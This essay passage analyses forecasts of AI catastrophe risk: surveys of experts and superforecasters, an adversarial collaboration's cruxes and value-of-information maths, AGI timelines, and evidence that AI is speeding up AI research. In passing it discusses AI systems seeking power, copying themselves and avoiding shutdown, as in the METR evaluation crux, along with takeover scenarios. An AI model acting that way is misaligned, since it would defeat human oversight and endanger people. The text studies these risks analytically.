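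On climate technology, by contrast, both groups expected too much progress. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 and experts expected 0.60 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million. Experts were also further off on the price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity. Perhaps the experts expected all kinds of technology to advance faster than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Across all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the experts answering within their own fields were about equally accurate.

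Participants' short-range accuracy gave little indication of whose extinction estimates to believe. Its correlations with their estimates of long-range risk were all close to zero, and the most accurate quarter of participants did not lean noticeably towards either camp.

So a superforecaster's record is a poor reason to defer to them about AI in 2100, and so is an expert's job. The superforecasters' misses on AI do suggest that in 2022 they underestimated how fast it would progress, and anyone whose low estimate of the risk depended on slow progress should raise it. But a superforecaster's low estimate may have depended instead on the belief that a government could shut down a misaligned system, and an AI's score on a mathematics test is almost no evidence about that.

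Individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The institute attributes this partly to the kinds of questions asked, which included some about slow-moving quantities and some about unlikely events that did not happen. A rule that predicts no change is also always right about human extinction until extinction happens. The next batch of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

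### How the question changes the answer

Look again at the three versions of the AI Impacts question. The loss-of-control version covers only some of the routes that the broad version covers, so its probability cannot be higher:

P(catastrophe from loss of control over AI) ≤ P(catastrophe from AI advances)

Yet the narrower event got the higher median estimate, 10% compared with 5% for the broader one. Different people answered the two versions, so nobody contradicted themselves. Medians jump easily when so many people answer in round numbers, but the mean was also higher for the narrower event (19.4% compared with 16.2%, a gap about 2.7 times its standard error), and the 2022 surveys showed the same order. Naming a way for things to go wrong seems to have made the catastrophe easier to imagine.

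Answers about dates varied even more with the wording of the question. In AI Impacts' survey, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every *task* by 2047, but did not reach 50% for every *occupation* until 2116. Researchers asked for the year in which the chance would reach 50% put machines that can do every task 17 years away, while those asked for the chance by a given year put them 34 years away.

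The Forecasting Research Institute found a much larger difference when it changed the response format in a survey of college graduates. People who gave percentages had a median of 5%, or 1 in 20, for the risk of human extinction. Others first saw examples of unlikely events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from a lightning strike, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their median was 1 in 15 million, which is lower by a factor of 750,000. The answers about AI in particular were also lower by nearly six orders of magnitude. The experiment changed the examples and the format together, so it can't separate their effects.

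A survey respondent who writes 5% may mean only "very unlikely". Grace replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that someone whose real guess was 0.0001%, and who felt obliged to write a whole number, would write 0 or 1. It would also be strange for 5% to mean a tiny chance when so many other respondents wrote 10% or 50%. One of the institute's staff, speaking personally, thought that the tournament's participants would be less susceptible than the public, since most of the experts already had views and superforecasters are used to odds. That seems likely, but an effect of this size could shrink a thousandfold and still be much larger than the gap between 3% and 0.38%. Ezra Karger, who helped run the tournament, says in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability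 domains". Most research on forecasting concerns events with a 20% to 80% chance of happening.

A team at University College London asked over 4,000 AI researchers "What worries you most about AI?" rather than asking for probabilities, and sorted the answers by hand. The most common topics were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). Existential risk accounted for 3.4%. Karanam, who did most of the sorting, argues in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that they mostly are not, and that media coverage of extinction gives a false picture of the field.

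The result shows that extinction is not most researchers' main concern, but that is compatible with a median of 5%, since people can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry more about something else. In the AI Impacts survey, 86% of respondents thought that the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, and the same population gave those medians for extinction or disempowerment. Karanam's team counted "alignment and control" (4.0%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%) separately from existential risk, though at least some of those answers are relevant to the misalignment argument.

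### Who chose to answer

Only 15% of the researchers whom AI Impacts contacted took part in 2023. If worried people were keener to answer, the results would exaggerate how worried the field is. Suppose that 40% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of catastrophe, and that people with this view were three times as likely to respond as everyone else. If p is their true share of the field, then

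3p / (3p + (1 − p)) = 0.40, so p ≈ 0.18

The true share would be 18%, less than half of what the survey found. That would require about 33% of the worried researchers to respond and about 11% of the rest.

AI Impacts thinks a bias that large is implausible. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and 95% of the people who answered any question reached the end, so few can have quit because of the questions about extinction. Some biases would even lower the estimates. Researchers with first degrees from Asia were less likely to respond, and those who did gave higher probabilities of extinction or disempowerment. The best reply is that the median was also 5% among people who said they had given little or very little thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines. These people are unlikely to have filled in the survey out of alarm.

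I find that a convincing defence of the sample. But if people who can barely remember thinking about the question give the same median as everyone else, the 5% may have little to do with the respondents' expertise. Researchers who had thought about it a lot gave a median of 9%, which, as in Field's survey, could reflect either learning or selection.

Open Philanthropy paid for this survey too, which could tempt the surveyors to please it. Grace answers that money for such surveys is easy to find, and that much of it goes to paying respondents, which is meant to reduce this kind of bias.

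The tournament's experts are harder to defend as a representative sample of their professions. *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, the organisers' post on the Effective Altruism Forum, invited readers to apply. Many people in the effective altruism movement regard existential risk as a priority, and 42% of the experts had been to one of its meetups, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The experts also dropped out more often (51%, compared with 19% of the superforecasters). A commenter on the post suggested that experts willing to spend months debating existential risk with strangers are probably more open than their colleagues to unorthodox ideas. The organisers warn in their report that the people who signed up do not represent experts in their fields. The 3% is therefore best read as the view of experts who were interested enough to take part.

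The safety leaders were a heavily selected group. They were attending the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, an event for people who work on these risks, and the published figures cover only those who agreed to share their answers. Critics objected that the organisers had invited people partly because they agreed with one cluster of ideas. Yet even among people who shared a profession and many assumptions, the answers ranged from 5% to 95%.

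Self-selection can be even stronger among people who attend an event. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked people attending a discussion at Harvard an adapted version of the AI Impacts question. Before the event began, their median answer was between 40% and 60%. The wording and answer boxes differed slightly from the original, and AI had advanced in the meantime, but much of the difference from the original survey's results must come from who chose to attend.

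Selection can also make a group's estimates of risk too low. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that expert surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about their field. People who expect a technology to cause harm have a reason not to build it, and a survey of its builders will miss those who stayed out for that reason.

### Why the totals cannot locate the disagreement

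Even if all these distortions were removed and AI experts still put the risk at 3% and superforecasters at 0.38%, we wouldn't know what they disagree about. Participants in the tournament who gave high probabilities for disaster from AI also tended to give high ones for pandemics and nuclear war, so part of the gap may reflect a general sense of how fragile the world is rather than views about AI in particular.

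The organisers also asked the superforecasters how likely AI would be to cause extinction by 2100 if AGI or something similarly transformative arrived by 2070. Their median rose more than fourfold, to about 1%, so doubts about timing were clearly keeping their estimate down. But 1% is only a third of what the experts gave without that assumption, so the superforecasters must also have been more hopeful about what happens after AGI arrives. They might have expected the systems to be safe, expected people to stop the ones that weren't, or thought that killing every human is very hard.

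## What happened when skeptics and concerned experts worked together

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about the risk of AI catastrophe and paid them to work out why. It used adversarial collaboration, in which opponents try to describe each other's views fairly and agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues published the results in 2024, and a journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, appeared in *Risk Analysis* in 2025.

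### Eight weeks of argument

The organisers chose eleven skeptics from the 2022 tournament. All had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%, and had stood out for their written reasoning and for being easy to work with. The eleven concerned participants were AI safety researchers and well-informed generalists, whom the organisers expected to put the chance of existential catastrophe above 10%. Because the organisers left out everyone in between, the study can't show how common either view is. It also provides little evidence about technical objections to the argument, since only two of the skeptics were domain experts of any kind.

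Participants argued on an online forum, and each had a video call every two weeks with someone from the other side. On these calls they summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their minds. Moderators sat in on about 35 of the calls. The skeptics also read a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky on why AI could make this the most important century, and most attended question sessions with AI risk experts from DeepMind, a British government research agency and Open Philanthropy. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the median concerned participant.

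The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, under the strict definition given earlier, which excludes permanent disempowerment. One concerned participant ended with a lower estimate after moving some probability from catastrophe to an AI takeover that would not meet that definition.

| Group | Median | Mean | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics, start | 0.10% | 0.54% | 0.0000001% to 3% |
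| Skeptics, end | 0.12% | 0.46% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned, start | 25% | 28.4% | 4% to 65% |
| Concerned, end | 20% | 23.8% | 2.4% to 55% |

After eight weeks, the most worried skeptic still gave a lower probability of AI catastrophe than the least worried concerned participant. Six of the concerned participants had lowered their estimates and none had raised them. Three of the six said they had changed their minds because governments and the public were taking AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4, so the drop is weaker evidence that the skeptics persuaded them. Among the skeptics, five raised their estimates, four lowered them and one corrected a typing error in theirs.

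Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the lack of agreement. The two sides might not have engaged properly with each other's arguments. They might expect different things to happen by 2030, or over the longer term. Or they might disagree about something broader than AI, such as what counts as good evidence.

### Whether the two sides understood each other

At the end of the project, participants listed the three best arguments on each side. Each group's account of the other side's case closely matched what that side wrote itself. The main difference was that skeptics often attributed to the concerned side the precautionary argument that people should take great care over an extreme danger even if it is unlikely. The concerned participants relied on this argument much less, presumably because they don't think the danger is unlikely.

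Rosenberg and colleagues call this moderate evidence against the first explanation in their summary but strong evidence in their conclusion. "Moderate" seems right, because someone can list an argument correctly without seeing why anyone finds it convincing, and some participants complained that the other side had misunderstood them. The skeptics also had extra reading and expert sessions on the case for concern, so the preparation was uneven.

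Newcomers seem to change their minds more easily. The Harvard event described earlier consisted of a 13-minute talk by Nate Soares, a longer conversation in which the host raised counterarguments, and questions from the audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* compares 89 people's answers before and after the event. Of the 15 who had previously heard only a little about the arguments, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten who described themselves as experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. The two groups had started with similar estimates, so the experts did not hold steady simply because their estimates were already higher.

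The comparison with the collaboration is loose, because Soares was the only invited advocate and is a co-author of the study, and the audience may have felt pressure to agree with him. Still, the skeptics had already spent months on the subject in the tournament, so they were more like the Harvard experts than like the newcomers. If people change their minds mainly when they first hear an argument, more hours of discussion would not have changed the skeptics' views much.

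It is also fairly normal for an adversarial collaboration to change nobody's mind. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had taken part in such projects said that they or their opponents had changed their beliefs, 24% said that neither had, and 41% said that it was complicated.

### How much an answer would be worth

To test the second explanation, participants and organisers suggested about 250 possible cruxes. The organisers turned the most promising into forecasting questions, nearly all of which would have answers by 2030. Participants spent about ten minutes on each of 33 questions and about an hour on each of four others.

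For each crux, a participant estimated how likely the event was and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if it happened. The organisers then worked out what the participant's estimate should be if the event did not happen. Take a concerned participant who gives catastrophe 25% and sees a 20% chance of some reassuring event, which would lower the estimate to 6.2%. If the event doesn't happen, the estimate has to rise to 29.7%, because the two possibilities must average out to the present figure:

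0.20 × 6.2% + 0.80 × 29.7% = 25%

The possible fall is large but unlikely, and the possible rise is small but likely, so they cancel out. Expected rises and falls cancel out for anyone with consistent beliefs, because a person who expects, on average, to be less worried next year should be less worried now. But a person can consistently expect their view to change without knowing in which direction, and value of information measures how much they expect it to change.

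Rosenberg and colleagues measure the distance with logarithms, because they think a move from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%. If q is the old probability and p the new one, the distance is

D(p, q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

Statisticians call this the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It gives the improvement in accuracy, under a standard scoring rule, that a forecaster should expect from switching from q to p if p is correct. Write u for the present probability of catastrophe, c for the chance of the event, u₁ for the probability of catastrophe if the event happens and u₀ for the probability if it doesn't. Then

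value of information = c × D(u₁, u) + (1 − c) × D(u₀, u)

With logarithms to base 10, the example gives

0.20 × D(0.062, 0.25) + 0.80 × D(0.297, 0.25) = 0.20 × 0.0536 + 0.80 × 0.0025 ≈ 0.0127

This number means little until we compare it with the best possible question, which is whether the catastrophe itself will happen. A crystal ball that answered that question would be worth

−u log u − (1 − u) log(1 − u) = 0.244

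The crux is therefore worth about 5% as much as knowing for certain what will happen. For half of the concerned participants, the best question in the study was worth at least about that much. For half of the skeptics, the best question was worth at least 9.5%. For a skeptic whose estimate is 1%, a crux worth 9.5% could have a 20% chance of raising the estimate to 3.37% and an 80% chance of lowering it to 0.41%. In absolute terms, that crux is worth less than a fifth as much as the concerned participant's. Its percentage is higher because the skeptic is already nearly certain, so knowing the outcome would teach them less.

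### Why the best shared crux closes so little of the gap

A question can be valuable to two people without bringing them any closer together. The companion measure, value of discrimination, compares their disagreement now with the disagreement they should expect once they know the answer. If a and b are their two probabilities, the disagreement is D(a, b) + D(b, a), and

value of discrimination = disagreement now − [c × disagreement if the event happens + (1 − c) × disagreement if it doesn't]

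A positive result means the two people should expect to end up closer together. They usually disagree about c as well, so the organisers combined their estimates of it by taking the geometric mean of the odds.

The best shared crux was whether METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems for dangerous capabilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can plan how to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down outside the laboratory. It was the most useful crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairings of a skeptic with a concerned participant.

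Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate the result with the pair in the middle of the ranking, whom they call Blake and Yael.

| | Blake (skeptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that testers find the capabilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Catastrophe, present estimate | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Catastrophe, if testers find them | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Catastrophe, if they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

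Their combined probability for a positive finding is 22%. Weighting the last two gaps accordingly gives an expected gap of 21.7 points, only one point less than the current gap. On the logarithmic scale, the expected reduction is about 5%.

If the tests found the dangerous capabilities, Yael would become much more worried and Blake would barely move, so they would end up further apart in percentage points. They are likely to end up closer only because the tests will probably find nothing, in which case Yael would relax a little. Neither result would make the two meet in the middle, which is what many people imagine a good crux does.

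Other skeptics would react more strongly than Blake. The median skeptic would raise their forecast from 0.1% to 1% after a positive finding, but gave such a finding only a 1% chance. To be consistent, a skeptic at 0.1% can expect at most a 10% chance of ever rising to 1%, since 10% of 1% is already 0.1%. The deadline also limits how much any crux can change forecasts, because a question that closes in 2030 leaves seventy years in which things could go right or wrong.

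A positive finding would make some of the concerned participants more worried, because it would mean that dangerous systems were coming sooner, and others less worried, because evaluators would have caught the problem in time.

### What each side wanted to know

The most valuable question for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. For the median skeptic, it was whether the median superforecaster from the tournament would put the risk at 5% or more in 2030. For the median concerned participant, it was whether three of five named alignment researchers would halve their estimates, which would not change the median skeptic's own estimate at all. This pattern may reflect good reasoning rather than blind loyalty, because if someone whose judgement you trust has changed their mind by 2030, they have probably seen evidence that would persuade you too.

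The next most valuable questions for skeptics were about visible danger: technology that could kill everyone, an AI that swings an election by itself, or a developer having to disable an expensive system after it sought power. Concerned participants would learn more from a war between major powers, METR's tests and progress on alignment. Several popular topics had no value for the median person in either group, including whether American economic growth would average 4% a year and whether the government would require testing before AI systems go on sale.

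At least one of the 2030 events appears to have happened already. Participants had forecast whether AI would provide the key parts of a solution to one of a set of famous mathematical problems, including the then-unsolved Millennium Prize problems. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved one of these, the Riemann hypothesis, with the company's AI, Claude (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, November 2026). The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's community certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). Under the rules, a panel makes the formal decision on whether the event has happened.

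The skeptics gave this event a 20% chance and the concerned participants 10%, so here the skeptics expected more from AI. But if it happened, the median skeptic would put the risk of catastrophe at 0.12% and the median concerned participant at 20%, both close to their existing estimates. By the participants' own account, one of the most impressive things AI could do by 2030 would barely affect their disagreement.

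The more valuable cruxes are harder to settle early. The surveys of superforecasters won't take place until 2030. A positive finding from METR's tests is probably closer than it was in 2023, but the Singapore Consensus still judged that AI was not capable enough for a loss of control.

There are good reasons to doubt that participants will react to events as they predicted. The organisers asked them twice what their estimates would be if AI caused two disasters in succession, the second larger than the first. When concerned participants had ten minutes to forecast, their median answer was 37%. When they had an hour, it was 17%, which was below the group's starting estimate, and individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%. Concerned participants also expected new AI policies to make little difference to their estimates, yet some became less worried during the project because politicians were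 paying attention. So few people answered that the ranking of many cruxes could be due to chance.

### The long term and the weight of theory

The third explanation, different expectations about the longer term, did better than the second. The two groups were close on whether powerful AI would exist by 2100, and much closer than before when the question covered a thousand years and harms short of extinction. Their written disagreements clustered in four areas:

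- how long it will take AI to surpass people by a wide margin in every relevant domain
- how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to human extinction
- whether killing everyone would remain difficult even for a very advanced AI
- how well society would respond to the dangers.

Two of the four areas belong to the last stage of the argument, loss of control and its outcome, where Good Judgment's superforecasters also differed most from Carlsmith. The organisers identified the areas by reading what people wrote, and they have no figures for how much of the gap each explains.

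The fourth explanation was a difference in worldview. Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. Skeptics started from the fact that humanity has survived for a very long time and that the world usually changes slowly. Concerned participants started from the extinction of many large mammals after humans arrived, and thought it would be more surprising if people survived alongside something much smarter than themselves.

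Skeptics also gave less weight to theoretical arguments with many steps. Blake thought that "whenever theory hits reality, reality usually overwhelms theory". For skeptics like him, showing that each step is plausible does little to support the conclusion, because the real world will probably depart from the theory at some step. They wanted evidence of AI systems doing something dangerous. The concerned participants knew that clever arguments about technology had often turned out wrong, but thought past cases were a poor guide to something as new as superhuman AI.

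One of the cruxes illustrates this difference. Both groups gave a 5% chance that by 2030 there would be a theoretical solution to the alignment problem that most people who had studied it carefully would accept. If it appeared, the median concerned participant's estimate of the risk would drop to 2%, and the median skeptic's would stay at 0.1%. The skeptic's estimate has less room to fall. The concerned team would also choose the experts who judged the solution, so trust in those experts may account for some of the difference.

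This may explain why each side found the other so frustrating. Concerned participants who asked for the faulty step in the argument often heard that long-range prediction is hard, while skeptics who asked how exactly an AI would kill everyone often got a general argument about how intelligent agents behave. The study doesn't show which way of thinking produces better forecasts, a question Rosenberg and colleagues would like to investigate.

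### Warning signs from interviews

The cruxes might have been weak because the participants had not thought of better ones. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) tried a different way of finding cruxes, interviewing 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Each interviewee estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then named events before then that would change the estimate. A conditional tree is a diagram of these answers that branches at each event and gives a revised probability of extinction at the end of every branch.

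The team turned the interviews into 75 forecasting questions. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each, and the team used their answers and other ratings to pick a shortlist for longer consideration. Eleven concerned experts each answered some of the shortlisted questions. On average, the superforecasters put the probability of extinction at 0.25% and the experts put it at 16.8%.

The method produced better questions. For events due by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions from the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold, judging by the superforecasters' answers. The table shows how much each group would learn from some of the events, as a percentage of the value of a crystal ball.

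| Event | Superforecasters | Concerned experts |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030, AI systems cut many people off from their money, voting, travel, the internet, housing or jobs | 3.6% | 1.3% |
| By 2030, experts think that pathogens able to cause extinction will soon be feasible and fairly cheap | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| By 2050, developers have to disable an expensive AI after it seeks power | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| By 2070, AI investment is high, experts agree alignment is very difficult and politicians pay too little attention | 0.5% | 10.2% |
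| By 2070, no AI system is both highly capable across many subjects and aligned | 0.4% | 14.7% |

Questions about concrete harm were the most informative for superforecasters, while experts found questions about the state of alignment most informative. The pattern resembles the one in the collaboration, but it isn't independent confirmation, because all eight superforecasters had also taken part in that project. Only four to eight people in each group answered any one question, and the differences between questions were not statistically significant. One superforecaster accounts for most of the 3.6% in the first row. This person gave the event a 0.5% chance but would raise their probability of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. The other seven averaged about 0.5% on the measure shown in that row.

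If there were no capable, aligned system in 2070, the experts would be more worried on average and the superforecasters less worried. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the superforecasters took this as a sign that nobody had built AGI of any kind.

The collaboration had considered cruxes one at a time, so it could not show their combined effect. McCaslin and colleagues later asked the superforecasters how likely extinction would be under every combination of four events, and seven replied. The events were the first three in the table and an AI-caused disaster by 2050 that kills more than a million people and leads to no effective response. By then, the seven put the probability of extinction at 0.94% on average, partly because one had moved from 1% to 4.2% since the previous summer. Their average would fall to about a third of that if none of the four events happened and rise to about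 10% if all of them did. That is still lower than the 16.8% that the concerned experts gave without assuming any of the events.

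## Whether capable AI agents will arrive, and how soon

Premises 1 and 2 hold that people will be able to build capable, strategically aware agents by 2070 and will have strong incentives to do so. Someone who doubts this could be doubting any of four claims, which tend to get mixed together:

- AI will match people at cognitive work.
- It will do so soon, within years rather than decades.
- It will speed up its own development.
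- Its capability will turn quickly into power in the world.

Few informed skeptics deny that AI will eventually match people, but most surveyed experts doubt that it will happen this decade. Thorstad rejects the claim that AI will rapidly improve itself, and the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the claim that capability will quickly lead to power. These positions are fairly independent. A person could expect AI to outperform every human scientist by 2040 and still expect it to change the world no faster than electricity did.

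### Skeptics expect powerful AI too

In the 2023 adversarial collaboration, Rosenberg and colleagues asked both camps how likely it was that AI exceeding human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains would exist by 2100. The median skeptic said 90%, and the median concerned participant said 88%. The two camps' estimates of catastrophe differed by a factor of more than 150. On the logarithmic scale used earlier, this question's contribution to that gap is slightly negative, because the skeptics gave the higher figure.

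Some skeptics thought that AI would also need strong physical abilities to do severe damage, and that many uncommon tasks would still require humans even after AI could do most cognitive work.

The camps were much further apart on when AI would displace humans "as the primary force that determines what happens in the future". To qualify, AI had to have at least as much power over humans as humans had over other species in 2023. The concerned participants' median date was 2045 and the skeptics' was 2450. These dates are not forecasts of catastrophe, because not everyone would regard this event as bad. Taken together, the skeptics' medians imply that people would live alongside AI that outthinks them for about three and a half centuries before it displaced them. The concerned group's medians imply a gap of a few decades at most.

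Newer forecasts come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a regular survey of AI scientists, economists, industry and policy specialists, superforecasters and members of the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's forecasts from April and May 2026. The last row of the table comes from a team whose reasoning appears later.

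| Who | When | Milestone | Median forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics in the collaboration | 2023 | AI exceeds people in over 95% of economically relevant domains | 90% by 2100 |
| Concerned participants | 2023 | The same | 88% by 2100 |
| LEAP experts | Spring 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 80% before 2100; if so, 2050 |
| LEAP superforecasters | Spring 2026 | The same | 80% before 2100; if so, 2047 |
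| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 (range, not a median) |

LEAP defines AGI as a system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the human's cost. A footnote gives a different test, beating the top human performance on the vast majority of such tasks, so panellists may not all have had the same threshold in mind.

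The year 2050 is easy to misread as the date by which the experts think AGI is as likely as not. It assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert thinks is only 80% likely. Multiplying the medians gives

0.80 × 0.50 = 40% by 2050

0.80 × 0.75 = 60% by 2065

so the overall chance passes 50% some time in the later 2050s. (This treats the medians as one person's views, which they may not be.)

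Superforecasters used to expect less from AI than experts did, but on the panel's question about AGI they now expect it slightly sooner than experts do. They also expected faster progress on METR's measure of the longest software tasks AI can complete with 80% success, where a task's length is the time a human expert needs to do it. The median superforecaster expected AI to manage eight-hour tasks by 2028, and the median expert by 2030. Both groups expected about three and a half hours for the end of 2026, and METR reported just over three hours for a new model before the survey had closed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* acknowledges that experts have underestimated this kind of progress before, so 2050 may be too late.

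### What fast progress does to the risk

In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Panellists answered for two scenarios. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is still a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks.

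| Median expert's probability of an AI catastrophe | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Optimists and pessimists both wrote that faster progress is more dangerous because it gives governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed more about how large a disaster would be, because some expected smaller harms to lead to protective rules before anything killed a tenth of humanity. The median expert attributes about two-thirds of all catastrophic risk this century to AI if progress is rapid and roughly 30% if it is slow.

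If AI rivals the best humans by 2030, the median expert's estimate of the risk of catastrophe rises from 2% to 10%. Ana, in the earlier example, became very worried once the agents existed, but the median expert still thinks catastrophe is unlikely, so most of the reassurance must come from later in the argument. The comparison is inexact because the 2% assumes slow progress only until 2030, which leaves seventy years for AGI to arrive. The 2% therefore already covers many futures with AGI, and the fivefold increase measures the effect of AGI arriving soon.

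The panel's 10% was for the death of a tenth of humanity, a much broader outcome than existential catastrophe in the strict sense, to which concerned participants gave 20% at the end of the collaboration. The two estimates are therefore less close than they may look. In the 2022 tournament, the median expert's probability of extinction from any cause was about a third of that for catastrophe, and the median superforecaster's was about a ninth. If the same ratios held here, the panel's 10% would correspond to between 1% and 3% for extinction. This conversion is rough, and an AI catastrophe might be more likely than other catastrophes to end in extinction.

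News about the speed of AI can therefore change such an expert's estimate only so much. Take someone who holds the median figures and considers only these two scenarios. If they give rapid progress a 20% chance, their overall risk by 2100 is

0.20 × 10% + 0.80 × 2% = 3.6%

If they later raise that chance to 80%, the total becomes 8.4%. No amount of evidence about speed alone could take them above 10%.

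### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025) that society may absorb even very capable AI slowly, which is one reason to expect fast progress without catastrophe. Thompson (2026) explains in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* that by "normal" they meant AI belongs with general-purpose technologies such as electricity, the car and the internet, not that it is boring or unimportant.

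Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing a method, building useful products with it and getting people to adopt them, each of which happens at its own speed. Factory owners gained little when they first replaced steam engines with electric motors. The large gains came decades later, after they had rebuilt their factories around electricity and reorganised the work. Similarly, a hospital that gets an excellent diagnostic system still has to test it, settle who is liable for mistakes and retrain its staff. Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish a system's capability from its power, which is its ability to change its surroundings. People can withhold power from a capable system, and usually do until it has proved reliable in less important work.

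*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) presented the best-known opposing view, a scenario in which AI takes over coding, then AI research, and becomes superintelligent within about a year. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, two of the most worried reviewers of Carlsmith's report, helped to write it. They considered 2027 the single most likely year, though their median dates were later. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress in the first year had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario, an estimate they later revised to about 75%.

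The two sides then set out their shared views in *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor 2025). They agreed that alignment remains unsolved and that developers can't rely on training alone to make AI safe. They wanted to keep AI from controlling critical systems on its own, and they supported transparency, independent audits and greater expertise in government. They also thought that AI might still fail at routine tasks at the end of the decade, even if its economic effect was as large as the internet's. Both sides accepted that AI able to do everything people can do would not be a normal technology if it arrived in the next few years, so much of their dispute was about whether it would arrive that soon.

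A year later the normal-technology side still expects capabilities to improve quickly. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call advanced AI transformative but say that the pace of its effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. They criticise people who think superintelligence would remove every obstacle, among whom they count many AI executives and some of the industry's harshest critics. They are almost as critical of people who defend existing institutions in their current form. In drug discovery, for example, AI may find candidate drugs much faster, but clinical trials still take years, and they want researchers to ask whether trials could safely become quicker.

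That last proposal shows why the argument offers limited comfort. People can remove bottlenecks, and they will have good reasons to remove some of them. Adoption barriers are also unusually low inside AI companies, which can use AI to improve AI without waiting for hospitals or courts to reorganise.

### Whether AI is already speeding up AI research

The most direct evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small METR team spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about fifteen employees. The team estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes probably mattered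 more in late 2025.

"Twice" is a loose figure, based partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on that scale have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that other reasonable analyses of the benchmarks give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how the team arrived at 80%.

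Progress on benchmarks can speed up without AI doing any research. Epoch AI, a research organisation, found that progress had sped up on three of four measures of capability, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. People could have invented that technique without help from AI. Evidence of self-improvement would need to show that better models are now making research faster.

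If they are, the effect on individual researchers must be much larger than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, explains why. A model's capability depends on the computing power used to train it and on the efficiency of the methods. Suppose computing power has supplied half of past progress and keeps growing at its old rate. To double the total, better methods must then supply three times as much as before:

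0.5 + 3 × 0.5 = 2

If computing power supplied only a third of past progress, methods would have to improve two and a half times as fast. Allowing for uncertainty about AI's contribution, Cotra uses a range of two to three. Better methods require research labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and computing power for experiments keeps growing as before, progress grows only with the square root of labour, so labour must speed up four to nine times (2² to 3²). Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which raises Cotra's rough estimate to ten. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve.

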